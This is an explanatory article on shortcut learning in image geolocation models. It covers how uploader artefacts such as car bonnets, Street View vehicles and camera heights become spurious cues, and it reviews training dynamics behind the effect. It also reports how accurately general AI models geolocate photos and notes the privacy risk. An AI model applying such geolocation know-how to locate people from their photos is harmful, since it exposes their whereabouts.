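# Shortcut learning from uploader artefacts in image geolocation models

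## Shortcut learning and photos from many uploaders

Image geolocation means working out where a photo was taken from its pixels alone. A geolocation model learns to do this from a large collection of photos with known coordinates, often several million, uploaded by thousands of people. Each uploader (the person or account that contributed a set of photos) tends to keep the same equipment and stay within a few regions. As a result, photos from one part of the world can share uploader artefacts, which are recurring features unrelated to the place, such as the bonnet of the uploader's car. A model can learn to recognise these artefacts instead of the place, which is an example of shortcut learning.

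Suppose a driver records several thousand photos of Kenyan roads through the windscreen, and every one shows the same dented red bonnet, which appears in nobody else's photos in the collection. After training, the model receives a new photo from the same car, showing a straight road, some scrub and the bonnet, and it outputs a point in Kenya. The country is right, but the model identified it from the bonnet. If the driver sells the car to someone in Zambia, the model will probably still place the new owner's windscreen photos in Kenya.

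That example is made up, but people who play the online game GeoGuessr openly do the same thing. Players see Google Street View images and guess the location on a map. Astruc, Dufour and colleagues (2024) mention in *OpenStreetView-5M* that players can recognise Ghana from a piece of duct tape on the roof rack of Google's car. A competitive player whose comments Willison (2025) collected says that cars follow the Street View car in Nigeria and Tunisia, and that image quality alone is enough to identify India.

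The closest tested evidence on models comes from *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One method in the study copies the location of the most similar photo in a database. It placed one Flickr photo correctly by matching it to other photos from the same account. When the test photographers' images were removed from the database, it missed by thousands of kilometres. The comparison doesn't separate the features that an account's photos share, so it doesn't show whether a car bonnet, a lens or a habit of framing led to the correct match.

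### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many odd failures of neural networks have the same underlying cause, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but relies on a cue the designers did not intend, and it fails when that cue no longer predicts the answer.

Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position, if not by other rules too, and nothing in the images shows which of these its designers wanted. People would use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved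 the shapes around.

Whether anyone notices a shortcut depends on the test data. Researchers usually shuffle a dataset and hold some of it back for testing, so the training and test images come from the same source and share the same regularities. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data differ systematically from the training data, for instance because they come from a new source. In the Kenyan example, shuffling puts photos with the red bonnet into both sets. A model that relies on the bonnet then scores as well on those photos as a model that uses regional cues. These are features of the place itself that recur across a region, such as road markings, vegetation or utility poles. On photos by other drivers, the two models' scores would differ. A high score on same-source test data is almost no evidence of which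 rule a model learned, which is why so much of the work on uploader artefacts is about how to split the data.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a medical case with the same structure. A model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospital systems apart almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and it combined that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The token predicts pneumonia only because the hospital determines both which token appears and what sort of patient comes in. The hospital is a confound, a third factor that links a cue to the answer even though the cue itself is not evidence about the thing in question. In geolocation the uploader is the confound, because the same person chose the car and the road.

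Because the definition includes the words "did not intend", whether something counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a model that its developers deliberately taught to recognise the generation of Google's camera car, its snorkel and specks of dirt. This is a good strategy for winning at GeoGuessr, but it becomes a shortcut in a model meant to place photos from any camera.

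### How a geolocation model works

Most specialised geolocation models have two parts. An image encoder turns the pixels into a vector of several hundred numbers that summarises the image, and a head turns the vector into a location. The simplest model from Astruc and colleagues uses CLIP, an encoder already trained to match images with captions, and leaves it unchanged. CLIP produces 768 numbers per image, and a small network learns to predict latitude and longitude directly from them by minimising the absolute error in the coordinates.

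The alternative to predicting coordinates directly is to divide the map into cells and have the head assign a probability to each. With the same encoder and photos, direct prediction put 35.7% of test photos in the right country, compared with 54.8% for a division into about 11,000 cells and 60.8% for a hybrid of the two methods.

Cells have a drawback of their own: an ordinary classification loss penalises a guess in the neighbouring cell as heavily as one on another continent. The fix by Haas, Skreta and colleagues, in *PIGEON*, was to give partial credit to nearby cells during training. The target value for cell *i* is

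exp(−(distance from the photo to the centre of cell *i* − distance from the photo to the centre of the true cell) / 75),

with distances in kilometres. A cell whose centre lies 75 km further away than the true cell's centre gets a target of 0.37, and one 300 km further away gets 0.02. To get from a cell to a point, the system takes the five likeliest cells and compares the new photo's vector with the average vectors of clusters of training photos inside them. Having settled on a cluster, it returns the location of the training photo in that cluster whose vector is closest.

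So the final answer is always the location of a training photo. Other systems use only this kind of search, without a head. One was IM2GPS, from 2008, which Haas and colleagues credit as the first modern attempt at worldwide geolocation. The search is an obvious way for uploader artefacts to affect the answer. The vector summarises the whole frame, including the bonnet, so the closest match may be close because the same car appears in both photos. A head that predicts cells or coordinates has the same weakness, though it is less visible, because it also works from a vector that mixes the scenery with everything else in view.

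To score the predictions, researchers mostly use the distance error, the share of photos in the right country or within some radius, and a measure from GeoGuessr called the Geoscore:

Geoscore = 5000 × exp(−distance in km / 1492.7)

The distance is measured along the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, a guess 300 km off earns 4,090, and a guess 3,000 km off earns 670. GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, so Haas and colleagues worked out the constant by recording results from the game. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form in which the constant is a tenth of the map's diagonal. For the world map, this is almost the same as the constant Haas and colleagues found.

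The Geoscore is less distorted by a few very large errors than average distance is, and unlike country accuracy, it doesn't allow larger errors in Russia than in Luxembourg. But it also gives a high score to a model that has only the region right. Someone who recognised the uploader, knew nothing else and guessed the middle of that uploader's usual area could easily be within 300 km and get more than four fifths of the points.

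### Where the photos come from

Training photos come mainly from two kinds of source. The older is Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose users often attach coordinates to their pictures. A widely used training set called MP-16 contains about 4.7 million Flickr photos. Haas and colleagues could obtain only 4,166,186 of them for PIGEOTTO, the version of their system for general photos, because some had disappeared since 2016. Flickr photos are personal pictures of things like food, pets, friends and holidays. Many give no hint of where they were taken, and those that do are often from tourist spots. Astruc and colleagues inspected Im2GPS3k, a common Flickr test set, and judged that nobody could locate 35% of its images from their content. This matters for shortcuts because training still rewards the model for predicting the coordinates attached to a photo of a dinner plate, even though the scene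 contains little legitimate evidence of location.

The other source is street-level imagery. Google's is the best known, but researchers may not redistribute it, and it cost about $1,000 per 150,000 images at the time of writing by Astruc and colleagues. They instead used Mapillary, where volunteers upload street-level photos, many from dashboard cameras, under a licence that allows reuse with attribution. Their dataset, OpenStreetView-5M, has 4,894,685 training and 210,122 test images from 225 countries and territories. They manually checked 4,500 images and estimated that 96.1% of the dataset's images contain enough information for an informed guess at the location.

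In both sources, the uploader is in practice an account, which is how Jiang and colleagues define the photographer of an image. An account corresponds only roughly to a person or a camera, since one person may own several cameras over the years and an organisation may run several cars under one name. Mapillary images also belong to sequences, each of which is a continuous series of street-level images that one uploader captured on one trip. Neighbouring images in a sequence show nearly the same road through the same windscreen, so they share both scenery and artefacts. Flickr photos have no such unit, although a week of holiday pictures from one phone comes close.

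The two sources also differ in how many photos each account supplies. The test images of OpenStreetView-5M come from 5,318 accounts, about 40 images each, and the ten largest accounts supply 18% of the total. YFCC4k, a Flickr test set, has 4,536 images from 3,481 accounts, but most of those accounts also appear in the Flickr photos that models train on. Jiang and colleagues found 2,437 of them in a 4.1-million-image version of MP-16. Those accounts supply 283,095 of its photos, about 116 each, which gives a model plenty of material to learn what one person's photos look like.

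### How well general models geolocate photos in 2026

General vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, have no geolocation head, so they write out coordinates when a user asks for them. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test on 6,000 Flickr photos, from which the company had filtered out images that are impossible to place. The models had no access to metadata, web search or other tools. The median error was 37 km for Claude Mythos Preview, 181 km for Claude Opus 5 and 385 km for Kimi K3, a model with openly available weights. GeoGuessr players in the top 0.01% have a median error of 151 km, but the comparison is loose because they saw Street View scenes and could move around in them.

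Results on street-level images are somewhat weaker. On 5,000 images from OpenStreetView-5M, Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini-3.8-Flash got the country right for 66% and GPT-6.1-Sol for 58%. Mao and colleagues tested 23 models on 42 rounds from GeoGuessr's world championship finals, letting them turn and move. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, against 4,770 for the human finalists. The human average is raised by taking the better of two players' guesses in every round. Mythos Preview was not tested. The best general models seem close to expert level, and ahead of it on some kinds of photo.

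Accuracy of this order is a risk to privacy, because people post photos without meaning to disclose where they are.

General models are also a useful comparison for the specialised ones. They do not train on or search the collection that accompanies a benchmark, so their scores can't rise because the same uploaders appear in that collection and the test photos. Their original training may still have included the Flickr photos. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues counted guesses within 10 metres of the true location. They found about 0.5% for both Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, against 14% for a search-based method whose database contained some of the test photos. The two models are therefore unlikely to have been reproducing stored coordinates. The result is weaker evidence on whether they had learned the look of a prolific uploader's photos, which could help with the country without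 ever producing a guess accurate to 10 metres.

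## How an uploader's equipment and habits come to reveal location

People mostly photograph the places where they live, work or travel, so a place influences who uploads photos of it. Each uploader brings the same car and camera to every trip, so the uploader determines which artefacts appear in the photos. An artefact therefore predicts a place in the dataset, although neither affects the other. A red car bonnet, for example, predicts Kenya only because an uploader who drove a red car took photos there.

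How well it predicts depends on both links. If the artefact and the place have no connection except through the uploader, then

P(place | artefact) = Σ P(place | uploader) × P(uploader | artefact),

where the sum runs over all uploaders. A white van's bonnet predicts little, because many uploaders drive white vans. A cracked windscreen may identify one lorry driver perfectly and still predict little, if that driver crosses ten countries. The red bonnet works because it belongs to one person and that person stays in Kenya.

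Amsterdam has collected its own street panoramas since 2016 and aims to cover every neighbourhood equally. In 2023 it gave the driving to three companies, each in a separate part of the city. For *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data*, Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord (2025) interviewed six people involved in the work and learned that the companies used cameras of 100, 48 and 72 megapixels. One company drove from August to October, another from April to September, and the third from spring until summer. The sharpness of a panorama and the state of the trees are therefore clues to the part of the city, purely because of how the city divided the work. Alpherts and colleagues warn that models could overfit to the difference in resolution and that the driving schedule could introduce seasonal bias, but they did not train a model to check.

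The place directly influences which equipment Google uses. Google's *Discover when, where, and how we collect 360 imagery* explains that terrain, climate and population density affect which fleet the company sends. Its portable camera can go on a backpack, a pickup, a snowmobile or a motorbike. For places that cars cannot reach, Google's *13 surprising ways we've collected Street View imagery around the world* describes a pedal tricycle and, on one occasion, sheep. Google's *Street View cumple 15 años* (2022) presents a newer camera that fits any vehicle with a roof rack, so local partners no longer need a special car. That probably makes vehicles an even better guide to the country, since each partner will use whatever vehicle it has.

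### How closely an uploader's photos cluster

The link from uploader to place is easiest to measure on Flickr. In *Where your photo is taken*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2014) sampled 221.8 million photos, 17.4 million of them with coordinates, from 973,179 accounts. They paired each photo that had coordinates with whichever of the same user's earlier uploads was taken closest in time. The two photos' coordinates were within a metre of each other in more than half of these pairs, and within 100 km in 93%. The one-metre figure is probably partly due to people dragging a whole batch of pictures to the same point on Flickr's map.

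The researchers then turned this into a prediction method that copies the location of the user's nearest photo in time. They excluded photos uploaded in the same batch, whose locations would not be available in practice. The method found the right 1 km grid cell for 63.5% of photos and the right 100 km cell for 89.1%. For users with no coordinates on any earlier photo, their best method used text tags and was right for 6.4% and 32.8% of photos at the same two scales. Neither method uses the image itself. A geolocation model has no account name or timestamp, so it would have to infer the account from the image, but doing so could make its predictions much more accurate.

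An uploader's identity reveals less about where a photo was taken if the day is unknown. Photos that one user took ten seconds apart were about 10 metres from each other on average, and at 2,000 seconds the distance was about a kilometre. Beyond 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, the time gap provided almost no information about distance. Liu and colleagues also tried a profile of all the tags a user had ever applied. For 100 km cells, the profile alone did nearly as well as the new photo's own tags (22.0% against 24.6%), but for 1 km cells it did far worse (1.2% against 6.0%). An uploader's identity therefore mostly indicates the region, which is enough for a good Geoscore.

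A French team in a 2013 contest to locate Flickr photos also used information about the user. *CEA LIST's participation at MediaEval 2013 placing task* (2013) reports that precision at 1 km rose from 0.268 to 0.434 when the team added this information. The team added a measure of how geographical each tag was at the same time, so the gain from the user information alone is unclear. Volunteers who record their daily drives for Mapillary may keep to even smaller areas than Flickr users do, but the Flickr figures don't show whether this is true.

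### The marks uploaders leave

The most visible artefacts are obstructions, such as a bonnet, a dashboard, a helmet or the arm of a camera mount. Their shape in the frame depends on the lens and the mount as well as the vehicle. In the 2026 forum discussion under Mapillary's *Maps 2.0*, one contributor points out that an extra-wide phone lens takes in more of the bonnet, and asks another whether the mount is as high on the windscreen as it will go. Two owners of the same model of red hatchback can therefore produce different obstructions, as can one owner who changes the mount.

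Some cameras also print text onto the picture. Astruc and colleagues found that under 5% of the images in OpenStreetView-5M have text along the bottom that gives the location. Readable coordinates are correct whoever the uploader is, but they are still a shortcut, because a model that relies on them learns nothing it could apply to a photo without them. The digits become illegible when an encoder shrinks the image to 224 × 224 pixels, and Astruc and colleagues recommend blurring them for models that work at higher resolution. But even illegible text might help a model if its colour and position are typical of one uploader's dashcam.

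Framing and mounting height are harder to notice. On flat ground, the horizon in a photo crosses every object at the height of the camera. A 2.2-metre wall therefore stays below the horizon if the camera is 2.45 metres up, but rises above it if the camera is at 2.05 metres. Google used these two heights in Japan before and after a privacy dispute, according to Asiajin, a website that covered the company's announcement. People had complained that the cameras could see over garden walls, and Google decided to photograph the country again from lower down, as the Associated Press reported in *Google to reshoot street views of Japanese cities* (2009). In principle, a model could recognise Google's Japanese images from the proportions of walls and passers-by, even if it recognised nothing Japanese in them.

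The times when an uploader takes images can also reveal location. Google's first images of Ghana came from one campaign in 2016. *History of Google Street View / Ghana*, a hobbyist's record by muziyemi, dates the photography to February in Accra, March in Cape Coast, April in Kumasi and Tamale, and May in Wa. Signs of the dry or rainy season in those images are therefore a clue to the city, although each of these cities has both seasons. GeoGuessr players use such clues deliberately, and Plonk It's *Beginner’s Guide to Geoguessr* directs them to a tool that shows when Google covered each region so that they can learn clues from the season. The player whose comments Willison collected mentions Russian roads full of smoke from forest fires and one road in Turkey in thick fog. Time of day should also be a clue, since someone who records the drive to work every morning will always have the low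 sun on the same side.

Cameras and image processing leave traces too, most of them invisible to people.

### What one red bonnet is worth

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of images from two countries, A and B. A red bonnet appears in 30% of the images from A, because one very active uploader lives there, and in 1% of the images from B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a photo with the bonnet comes from A is

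(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.97.

Now take a rule that uses only the bonnet. It answers A when the bonnet is there and B when it isn't. The rule gets 30% of the images from A right and 99% of those from B, so its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 64.5%.

That is 14.5 percentage points better than a coin toss, from a cue that is missing from most of the photos.

Information theory gives another way to measure the cue. Before anyone looks at the photo, the uncertainty between two equally likely countries is 1 bit. It drops to 0.21 bits for the 15.5% of photos with the bonnet, but only to 0.98 bits for the other 84.5%, because the absence of a red bonnet is only slight evidence for B. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.86 bits, so the cue carries about 0.14 bits. This average is small because most photos don't show the bonnet, but in those that do, the cue nearly determines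 the country.

If the rule is then tested on new uploaders and none of them drives a red car, it always answers B and is right half the time. Its accuracy is also 50% if red cars are equally common among new uploaders in both countries, because a share *r* of red bonnets in each gives 0.5 × *r* + 0.5 × (1 − *r*) = 0.5. Accuracy falls below chance, to 35.5%, if the new data instead contain an active red-car driver in B, so that the proportions are reversed.

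A rule based on one car bonnet is fairly weak, but a real collection has thousands of uploaders. If a model could recognise every uploader from the photo, and every uploader kept to one country, a rule based on uploaders alone would score 100% on that collection without using any scenery, but it would do no better than guessing on photos from new uploaders.

### Which car drove in which country

Google is formally a single uploader on Street View, but its vehicles differ as if they belonged to many uploaders. Astruc and colleagues write that street-level images typically come from a small fleet serving one region, which ties location to the cars and sensors. Their example is the duct tape on the roof rack in Ghana. Players have worked out many more of these links and turned them into training material. One list of Google's own vehicles, by trausi in *A Learnable Meta World*, has 19 entries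 for 17 countries. In the Dominican Republic, for instance, the car has a white front and a roof rack filled with thick black rubber stripes. Similar cars drove in Guatemala and Curaçao, but without the stripes.

Beginners are taught these tricks too. In trausi's *A Learnable Meta Africa*, a list for beginners, ten of the 17 clues concern Google's vehicles or the cars that escorted them. The other seven are regional, such as South Africa's yellow road lines and the landscape of Lesotho. Even in the entry on Botswana's dry, flat scenery, trausi advises players to confirm the guess by the white back of the Google car.

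Vehicles can also help identify the region within a country. According to Geometas' *Mongolia Metas*, another guide for players, bars filled with black rubber indicate western Mongolia or the capital, Ulaanbaatar, and bars without rubber indicate the east. Such a precise regional cue would be hard to find in the landscape of an empty steppe.

The clues go out of date, however, when Google sends a new car. Players know Kenya for the snorkel, a raised air intake, on the front of the vehicle. But according to Geometas' *Kenya Metas*, images since 2022 come from a different car, and the truck can appear with a snorkel, an antenna, both or neither. Ghana's images had barely changed for nearly a decade, according to News Ghana's *Google Refreshes Ghana Street View After a Decade*, so players had plenty of time to learn about the tape. Google has now published a large update and brought a new camera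 to the country in 2026, as it announced in *Experience the vibrant beauty of Ghana like never before*. If nobody put tape on the new rack, a photo without tape is no longer evidence against Ghana.

The same may soon happen to a clue in the Balkans. Willison's player recognises Senegal, Montenegro and Albania by large rifts in the sky, where the software stitched the panorama together badly. AlbaniaTech's *Google Street View Returns to Albania with Updated Imagery Across the Country* (2026) reports new imagery for both Albania and Montenegro, from a drive of more than 103,000 km that also covered North Macedonia and Serbia.

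*Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* describes ETHAN, a system that deliberately uses Google's cars as clues to location. Its prompt takes a vision-language model through a fixed series of steps, starting with identifying the Google car and anything distinctive about it. The prompt's example is "Generation 4 grey car with a snorkel". The model considers road lines, landscape and signs only after this step. ETHAN played 41 games of GeoGuessr against randomly chosen people and won 85% of them, averaging 4,550 points to their 4,120.

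The researchers did not test ETHAN without that step, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from the cars. For their other experiments they divided about 50,000 images at random, so the same car could appear in both the training and the test images. They worry about geolocation because it threatens privacy, and they imagine a coffee shop customer whose snapshot reveals where a journalist is meeting a whistleblower. A photo like that has no Google car in it, so the first step of the prompt would not help, and the win rate in GeoGuessr probably overstates the danger.

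A non-exhaustive search for studies of vehicle cues found none that isolates the effect of a bonnet or a helmet on a geolocation model. The players' lists show that such cues exist and are strong enough for people to learn. A separate test is needed to determine whether a given model relies on them.

### Telling an artefact from a regional cue

Regional cues depend on the place, while uploader artefacts follow the uploader from place to place. If a different uploader photographed the same road, the road markings and utility poles would still be in the photo, but the dented red bonnet would not. If the first uploader went to another country, their photos would still show the bonnet but not those poles.

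Some features are harder to classify with this test. In Nigeria, police cars follow Google's camera car, and in a photo they look like ordinary traffic. Another uploader on the same road would have no escort, so the police car is an artefact even though it isn't part of the uploader's own equipment. A motorcycle helmet can be either a regional clue or an artefact. Flashcards on the study site Knowt list a red vest and helmet on motorcyclists as a sign of Rwanda. That clue is regional because any uploader would photograph other motorcyclists on the road, but the rim of the uploader's own helmet at the top of the frame is an artefact.

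But suppose that most vehicles in a region are motorcycles. More of its uploaders will then ride one, so a helmet rim is real evidence for the region, even when the rider is new to the dataset. The same is true of a type of car that is common in one country. Suppose that 20% of all drivers in country A have red cars, compared with 10% in country B. An image from an unknown driver that shows a red bonnet then has a 67% probability of being from A. In the training data, where one person supplied most of the red bonnets, the probability is 97%. The bonnet-only rule would score 55% on new uploaders, which is better than chance but well below 64.5%. Asking whether such a cue is legitimate makes little sense, because the model is right to use it but gives it too much weight.

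An obstruction can contain a regional cue. A dashboard with the steering wheel on the right suggests a country that drives on the left, whoever owns the car, while a scratch on the same dashboard can only help identify the owner.

The Japanese camera height is a harder case because the place did cause it. Google attributed the change to "the unique characteristics of many Japanese roads" in a statement quoted in *Japan forces Google climbdown on Street View*. But a volunteer with a phone on the windscreen has no reason to follow Google's rule, so the cue disappears when the uploader changes. Images from a portable camera are similar. Players associate Egypt with sandstone scenes shot from a low viewpoint with no car shadow. Anyone photographing a monument that has no road would have to walk. The missing car is therefore fair evidence that the site is closed to traffic, but it suggests Egypt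 in particular only because of where Google chose to walk.

### Whether any cue that predicts is fair

GeoGuessr players see nothing wrong with using these cues. Willison's player ends his list of smoke, fog and badly stitched skies by calling it endless, "which is why it's so fun". There is also a serious argument for using them, since a cue that predicts the answer is evidence, and ignoring evidence makes predictions worse. Some useful applications depend on knowing the uploader. Liu and colleagues openly used people's histories to suggest locations for their new photos. An investigator who wants to know where an account's owner has been also has good reason to use the car as evidence.

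Astruc and colleagues take the other view and call the link between cars and places a pitfall. They want to know whether a model has learned about geography, and recognising the tape on a roof rack doesn't show that it has. On this view, a cue is a shortcut if it fails in the intended use, no matter how well it predicts location in the available data.

The disagreement is mostly about which photos the model will receive. Let *s* be the share of future photos that come from uploaders in the training data, and assume that other uploaders' cars have no connection with the country. The expected accuracy of the bonnet-only rule is then 50% + 14.5 × *s* percentage points. In GeoGuessr, *s* is close to 1, at least until Google changes the car, so the players are right to use the bonnet. For a model that has to locate photos from new uploaders, *s* is close to 0, and the bonnet adds almost nothing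 on average.

That average includes some bad individual errors. If a stranger in B uploads a photo with a red bonnet, a model that learned its probabilities from the original data and has no other clues would still assign A a 97% probability.

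## Why training favours the artefact over the scenery

Ordinary training does not distinguish evidence about a place from evidence about an uploader. The model makes a prediction for every training photo, a loss function turns each error into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the average:

average loss = (1/*n*) × Σ loss(prediction for photo *i*, true location of photo *i*).

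The true location gives the model the correct answer but doesn't specify which part of the photo should lead to it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about class labels, which identify a class without describing its attributes. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this kind of learning selects any feature that is enough to tell the training examples apart. If responding to the red bonnet lowers the average loss, training will strengthen that response.

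This explains why a model uses the bonnet at all, but not why it would rely on the bonnet when the scenery is a better guide. Part of the reason is that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes the weights in small steps, and a strong signal moves its weight faster than a weak one.

### Two cues in a logistic model

Suppose a model has to tell country A (*y* = +1) from country B (*y* = −1), with equal numbers of photos from each. For each photo, it receives one number for the artefact and one for the scenery. The artefact number is +3 or −3, and its sign matches *y* in 80% of photos. The scenery number is +1 or −1, and its sign matches *y* in 95%. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score *f*, and predicts A if *f* is positive. Its loss on a photo is log(1 + exp(−*y* × *f*)). Both weights start at zero.

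At that point, the loss falls fastest if each weight moves in proportion to half the average of *y* times its feature. For a feature with amplitude *a* and reliability *r*, this average is

*a* × *r* − *a* × (1 − *r*) = *a* × (2*r* − 1),

which is 1.8 for the artefact and 0.9 for the scenery. The amplitude counts a second time when the model multiplies the new weight by the feature. After one step of size *η*, each feature therefore contributes

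(*η*/2) × *a*² × (2*r* − 1)

to the score. Without the common factor *η*/2, that is 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for the artefact and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the scenery. Whenever the two disagree, the model follows the artefact, so it is right 80% of the time when it could be right 95% of the time. The artefact would have led even with an amplitude of 1.23.

In a real image, amplitude corresponds roughly to contrast and size. Nine pixels that each carry a cue with amplitude 1 have the same effect as a single number with amplitude 3, because the squares of their amplitudes add up. A bonnet across the bottom of the frame therefore has a large advantage over a thin utility pole early in training.

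In this small model, the artefact's lead doesn't last. If the two cues fail independently, the average loss is lowest when the artefact contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the score and the scenery contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. With a step size of 0.1, the scenery overtakes the artefact after roughly 50 steps, and accuracy rises to 95%. The artefact keeps some weight because it is real evidence within this dataset.

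The toy model therefore explains which cue a network learns first, but not why a fully trained network would still depend on the artefact. It leaves out at least three things that could make the artefact's early advantage last. A real network has to learn to detect the scenery, which the toy model receives as a ready-made number. A real network can also memorise individual training photos, and its developers usually penalise large weights.

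### Simple cues and available cues

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strongly networks rely on the easiest cue. The researchers made images with a handwritten digit on top and a photo of a vehicle underneath. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either cue was enough to identify the class. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then randomised either the digit or the vehicle in the test images. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were random, but random vehicles made no difference. Yet one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it was trained on the vehicles alone.

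Researchers had mostly treated this simplicity bias as an advantage, since it might explain why large networks generalise well. Shah and colleagues showed that it can also lower accuracy on data from the same source. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In one dataset, a simple cue gave 95% accuracy with a single straight boundary, while dozens of complex cues each allowed 100% accuracy but needed a boundary with six pieces. Six networks of different sizes all scored 94% to 95% on test data, and fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple cue. After they removed that cue, networks of the same sizes learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

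On the training data, the same six networks had scored between 98.4% and 99.9%. The simple cue can't explain scores that high, and the networks weren't using the other cues, so they had presumably memorised most of the examples where the simple cue failed.

The digit-and-vehicle result is not inevitable. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on this kind of image in rounds, using a modified form of gradient descent. Networks from later rounds contained more information about the vehicle half. In a more practical image test, though, combining networks trained this way worked no better than combining ordinary ones.

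The meaning of "simple" is also less clear now. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several non-equivalent notions of simplicity. *Position* (2026) suggests that training may favour patterns because they are frequent, and that frequent patterns happen to be simple, either in nature or in the data people collect. This distinction makes little difference for uploader artefacts, since a car bonnet that fills the same part of thousands of photos is both simple and frequent.

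Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the answer, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They generated 3,200 training examples with two correlated cues and kept the less available one at 90% reliability. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of both, so they measured how much more a network relied on the available cue than the ideal classifier did. Networks relied too much on the available cue when it was 85% reliable and had 64 times the amplitude of the other cue, and the excess was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of this bias, which fits the recovery in the logistic model above, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

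The researchers found the same effect in images of a circle and a square at random positions, where the colour of each shape was a cue. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too much on the circle when it was four times the size of the square, even if the circle's colour was the less reliable cue. Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match their habitat. Accuracy on birds shown against the wrong habitat improved when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour.

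Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) support this distinction in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, where they found that shortcuts in several image datasets were less predictive than the intended cues but more available. They also showed that a shortcut can still dominate when a method restrains the tendency of training to push examples as far as possible from the decision boundary, which earlier researchers had considered the main cause. In their analysis, even a linear network can keep depending on a shortcut after training if a large share of the examples contain it. This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues finding almost no bias in linear models, because their experiment varied the strength of a cue and not the number of examples that share it.

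### Memorising the exceptions

A driver who usually stays in Kenya may upload a few photos from Uganda. These should teach the model not to rely on the car's bonnet to identify the country, but a large network can fit them without learning this.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied a model almost identical to the logistic one above. Their spurious cue had five times the scale of the intended cue and was right for 90% of the training examples, while the intended cue was always right. With only these two cues, the model first learned the spurious one, then shifted to the intended one to fix its remaining errors. When each example also had its own random features, the model used them to memorise the examples where the spurious cue was wrong. This brought the training loss down to zero, leaving no error to shift the weights towards the intended cue,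 and the model followed the spurious cue on new examples. Photos contain many details that a model could memorise in the same way, such as an unusual cloud or a parked van.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, had already seen this pattern in photos. One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women. They gave rare groups, such as blond men, extra weight in the training loss and trained networks of increasing width. The narrowest network had a test error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, against 42.4% for the best model that fitted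 all the training data. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so using a small network is not enough by itself.

Their explanation is that training favours whichever solution has to memorise fewer examples. A model that relies on either the spurious cue or a noisy intended cue has to memorise the examples where that cue fails. They proved a version of this for a linear model and tested it in simulations. When the spurious cue was right for only half of the examples, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on the group with the highest error.

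With the reliabilities in the logistic model, the scenery leaves fewer exceptions than the artefact, 50 per 1,000 photos against 200. But if the scenery identified the country in only 70% of photos and the uploader did so in 95%, the scenery would leave 300 exceptions and the artefact 50. Flickr is probably closer to the second case, because many of its photos contain no usable clue to the location.

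The finding has held up. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorised exceptions to a small share of a network's neurons. In recent tests by Gowda and colleagues, a network trained in the usual way correctly classified 95.3% of land birds on land but only 12.5% of waterbirds on land.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can make a model depend more on a spurious cue. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved that linear regression without a penalty learns, on average, no dependence on a spurious cue that adds no information to the intended one. Adding a penalty introduces some dependence, and the penalty that scores best on test data from the same source is in the range where strengthening it further increases that dependence. They also showed that one kind of very wide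 nonlinear model behaves as if it had a penalty even when it has none. A developer who tunes a geolocation model's penalty on photos from familiar uploaders might therefore increase its reliance on artefacts without noticing. However, Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty improved results for the worst-performing group in their large models, so the effect depends on the model and on how the training loss weights the groups.

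### What strengthens the effect in a photo collection

These experiments didn't use geolocation data, so applying them to uploaders is an inference. They apply most directly to regions with few uploaders. If one person took all the photos of a region, that person's bonnet can appear in every photo. With 100 equally active uploaders, each bonnet appears in 1% of the photos. If no photos from elsewhere show that bonnet, its contribution to the first gradient update in a logistic model is a hundredth as large. The network also has 100 artefacts to learn instead of one.

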